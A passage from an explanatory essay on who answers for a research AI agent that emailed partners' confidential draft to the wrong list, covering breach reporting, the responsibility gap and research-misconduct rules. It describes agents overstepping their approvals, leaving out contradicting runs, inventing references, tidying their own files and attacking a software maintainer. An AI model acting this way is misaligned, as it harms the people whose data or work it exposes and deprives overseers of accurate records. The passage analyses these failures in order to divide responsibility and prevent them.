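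An incident involving participants' data also concerns the data provider. UK Biobank tells researchers who share its data by mistake to contact it immediately, and offers to help fix the problem. It may cut off access for anyone who doesn't report a possible breach, so a researcher shouldn't wait until she is certain one has occurred. UK Biobank scans public code daily, but these scans can't detect a misdirected email, so UK Biobank would depend on the researcher to report one.

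British data protection law also sets a deadline for reporting some breaches. According to the ICO's *What is an accidental personal information breach?*, an organisation must record every breach. If a breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, the organisation must report it, where possible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high. If the postdoc works at a British university and a message in the partners' thread mentions a co-author's surgery, the postdoc should tell the data protection officer that day and leave the officer to judge the risk.

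An ethics committee may also need to know about an incident. UK Biobank informed its research ethics committee of one under the standard conditions of its approval, according to a statement published by the Science Media Centre. No participants' data got out in the postdoc's case, so her IRB probably has nothing to review.

No regulator sets a deadline for telling the partners about their draft, but the partners may have the most to do in response. They might want to post it as a preprint to protect their priority, or ask whether the disclosure affects a patent. The postdoc should tell them which version was sent out, who received it, that the model provider also has it, and what she still doesn't know.

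### Answering for an agent as for oneself

The computing centres' rule, described earlier, treats an agent's acts as the account holder's own. Under the University of Arizona's policy, researchers remain responsible for anything that happens under their credentials, even when they use AI. After an incident, researchers must also help staff work out what an agent did.

This gives the postdoc a reason to take care and the partners a clear person to complain to. Otherwise, she could blame the software, the vendor could blame her settings, and the partners would have to work out who was right.

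The rule is harder to defend when the account holder had little choice. Suppose the principal investigator picked the agent and told everyone to use it, and IT staff configured the harness. The postdoc had no reason to expect that it would count a message to a different list as a retry. She would then be blamed for other people's decisions, and someone on a two-year contract can't easily refuse a tool her supervisor chose.

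Placing all the blame on her could also make incidents worse, because people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. UK Biobank's approach is better because it offers help with mistakes and threatens only people who don't report them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident, to find faults in the system rather than to assign blame.

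Holding the account holder responsible is much less unfair if "responsible" means that she has to explain what happened, report it and help fix it. Whether she is also to blame depends on what she knew and what she could have done.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for some machines nobody may be to blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
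2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do.
3. It would therefore be unjust to hold them responsible for some of its acts, and the machine can't be responsible either.
4. Society has to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the developer can't predict what an agent will do for a particular user, and that the user can't predict it either, even after writing the prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain from developer to operator, user, agent and tools, in which no single link is obviously responsible for the harm.

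The argument depends heavily on how much a person has to predict to be responsible. The postdoc could have known that an agent with permission to send mail might send it to the wrong people, even if she couldn't have known that it would pick the consortium list at 16:05. That general knowledge is usually enough to expect precautions, just as a dog's owner is expected to take precautions without knowing which visitor it will bite. Several people may also each have a share of the responsibility, so the lack of one obvious culprit doesn't mean that nobody is responsible.

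Responsibility is still difficult to assign in some cases. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that it may become too diffuse to matter, and considers agents that keep running after their owner has died or hidden behind shell companies. A university agent tied to a named account is very different from these agents. The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer was more like them, because its operator was anonymous.

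In an influential reply, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can control an autonomous system without directing each of its acts if the system meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires its behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires its actions to lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

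The email fails the tracking condition because the partners had a good reason for keeping their draft from the agent, and nothing in the set-up made the agent's behaviour respond to that reason. Blocking attachments from the partners would have done so. Whether the email meets the tracing condition depends on the people involved. A postdoc who had tested how the harness handles retries would satisfy it, but one who had received only a login and a deadline probably wouldn't, and perhaps nobody else in the group would either.

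On this view, people create a responsibility gap largely by deploying a system badly, and they can be responsible for that decision even if they couldn't foresee the particular act. This is a more convincing account of a research group than Matthias's, because the group chose to connect the agent to the mailbox. But the reply is more useful for setting up an agent than for dividing blame afterwards. A university could also abuse the tracing condition by giving a junior researcher an hour's training and naming her as the person who understands the system. She also needs the power to change the settings or stop the project.

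### What others could answer for

A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party controlled, knew and could have changed. It would not use percentages, because nobody can measure responsibility that precisely.

| Who | What they controlled | What they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | The task, the mailbox's contents and her approval | Overlooking the attachment and not testing retries |
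| Principal investigator | The choice of agent, the deadline and the promise to the partners | Requiring the tool without time or training to use it safely |
| University | The licence, default settings and logs | Approving a mail connector without limits on recipients |
| Model provider | The model and, if it also makes the harness, the approval system | Treating a message to a new list as already approved |

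Some rules already give responsibilities to people other than the account holder. *Policies*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks's research computing centre (UAF-RCS), makes principal investigators responsible for all activity on their projects, including other members' actions. Under Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)*, principal investigators and researchers must work with the research office and the computing centre to secure their data. An investigator who promised the partners that the agent wouldn't read their draft should have checked that it had no access to the draft.

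Universities have reason to accept a share of the responsibility because one group's failure can hurt others. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that UK Biobank blocked researchers' access to its data after the sale listings described earlier. Groups with no part in the incident therefore lost time on their own projects. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. This is much easier to do before an incident.

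Model providers are the hardest party to hold to their share of the responsibility. The Coalition for Secure AI makes them responsible for the model's robustness, safety training and standard guardrails, and leaves context, filtering and monitoring to the organisations that use it. But a contract may limit the provider's liability, and the access programmes described earlier often left liability unstated. A university, unlike a postdoc, can negotiate those terms when it buys the agent.

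The shares of blame would change with the facts. If the postdoc had turned off approvals against the group's rules, most of the blame would be hers. If the provider had known about the fault with retries and kept quiet, it would deserve more blame than she does. In either case, the partners would still need one person to talk to. The best choice is usually the principal investigator, who made the promise and has more power than the postdoc to put things right.

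### When an error becomes research misconduct

Leaking a draft breaks a confidence, but it isn't research misconduct under the US Public Health Service's rules, which cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in research the service supports, including NIH-supported research. The Office of Research Integrity (2024), which oversees the rules, issued a revised version that applies to allegations institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026. Under that version, fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and falsification includes changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research.

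An agent can easily produce either. In a reminder written with the Office of Research Integrity, NIH lists situations it may consider:

- generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained them another way
- generating an entire paper or application with AI tools, including agents, that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information
- altering images with AI without full disclosure
- presenting non-existent references as real
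- copying substantial text through AI tools without disclosure

Under the current regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, a finding of misconduct requires more than a false result. The person must have departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or the government must prove that misconduct is more likely than not, and whoever decides the case must consider credible evidence of honest error.

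Most disputes about agents will probably be over whether a researcher was reckless. According to *Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the final rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The proposed version had referred to acting "without proper caution" despite a known risk. The change helps a researcher who took some care, even if too little, but not one who knew that her agent invents references and submitted its work unread.

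| What happens | Likely view |
|---|---|
| The agent invents a reference, and the postdoc checks the list but misses it | Honest error, which she should correct |
| The agent has invented references before, and she submits its next paper unread | Possibly reckless fabrication |
| The agent leaves out runs that contradict the result, and she notices but reports the rest as complete | Knowing falsification |
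| The agent repeats the partners' idea from its memory, and she has no reason to recognise it | Probably not misconduct, though she owes them credit |

"Accepted practices" is the least settled part of the test, because researchers have few established customs for agents. The regulation includes practices that Public Health Service funders establish. NIH's reminder to describe AI use clearly and check every reference may therefore count, although it is less formal than a policy. The Office of Research Integrity is still preparing guidance on AI.

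An agent can't be found guilty of research misconduct, because an investigation that recommends a finding must name the individuals who committed the misconduct. The US National Science Foundation's definition, which NIH quotes, covers misconduct committed "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. A principal investigator who only supervised the work isn't automatically guilty, because the test is each person's own state of mind. That makes the misconduct rule fairer to junior staff than the computing centres' rule.

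The postdoc's defence may depend on her log. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research* recommends keeping the prompts, code, data versions, random seeds and tool outputs behind each run. With those records, she could show that the agent dropped the contradictory runs before she saw any results. If a researcher knowingly destroys relevant research records after learning of an allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over, the regulation treats that as evidence of misconduct. As soon as she hears of an allegation, she should switch off the 90-day deletion of transcripts and stop the agent from tidying its own files.
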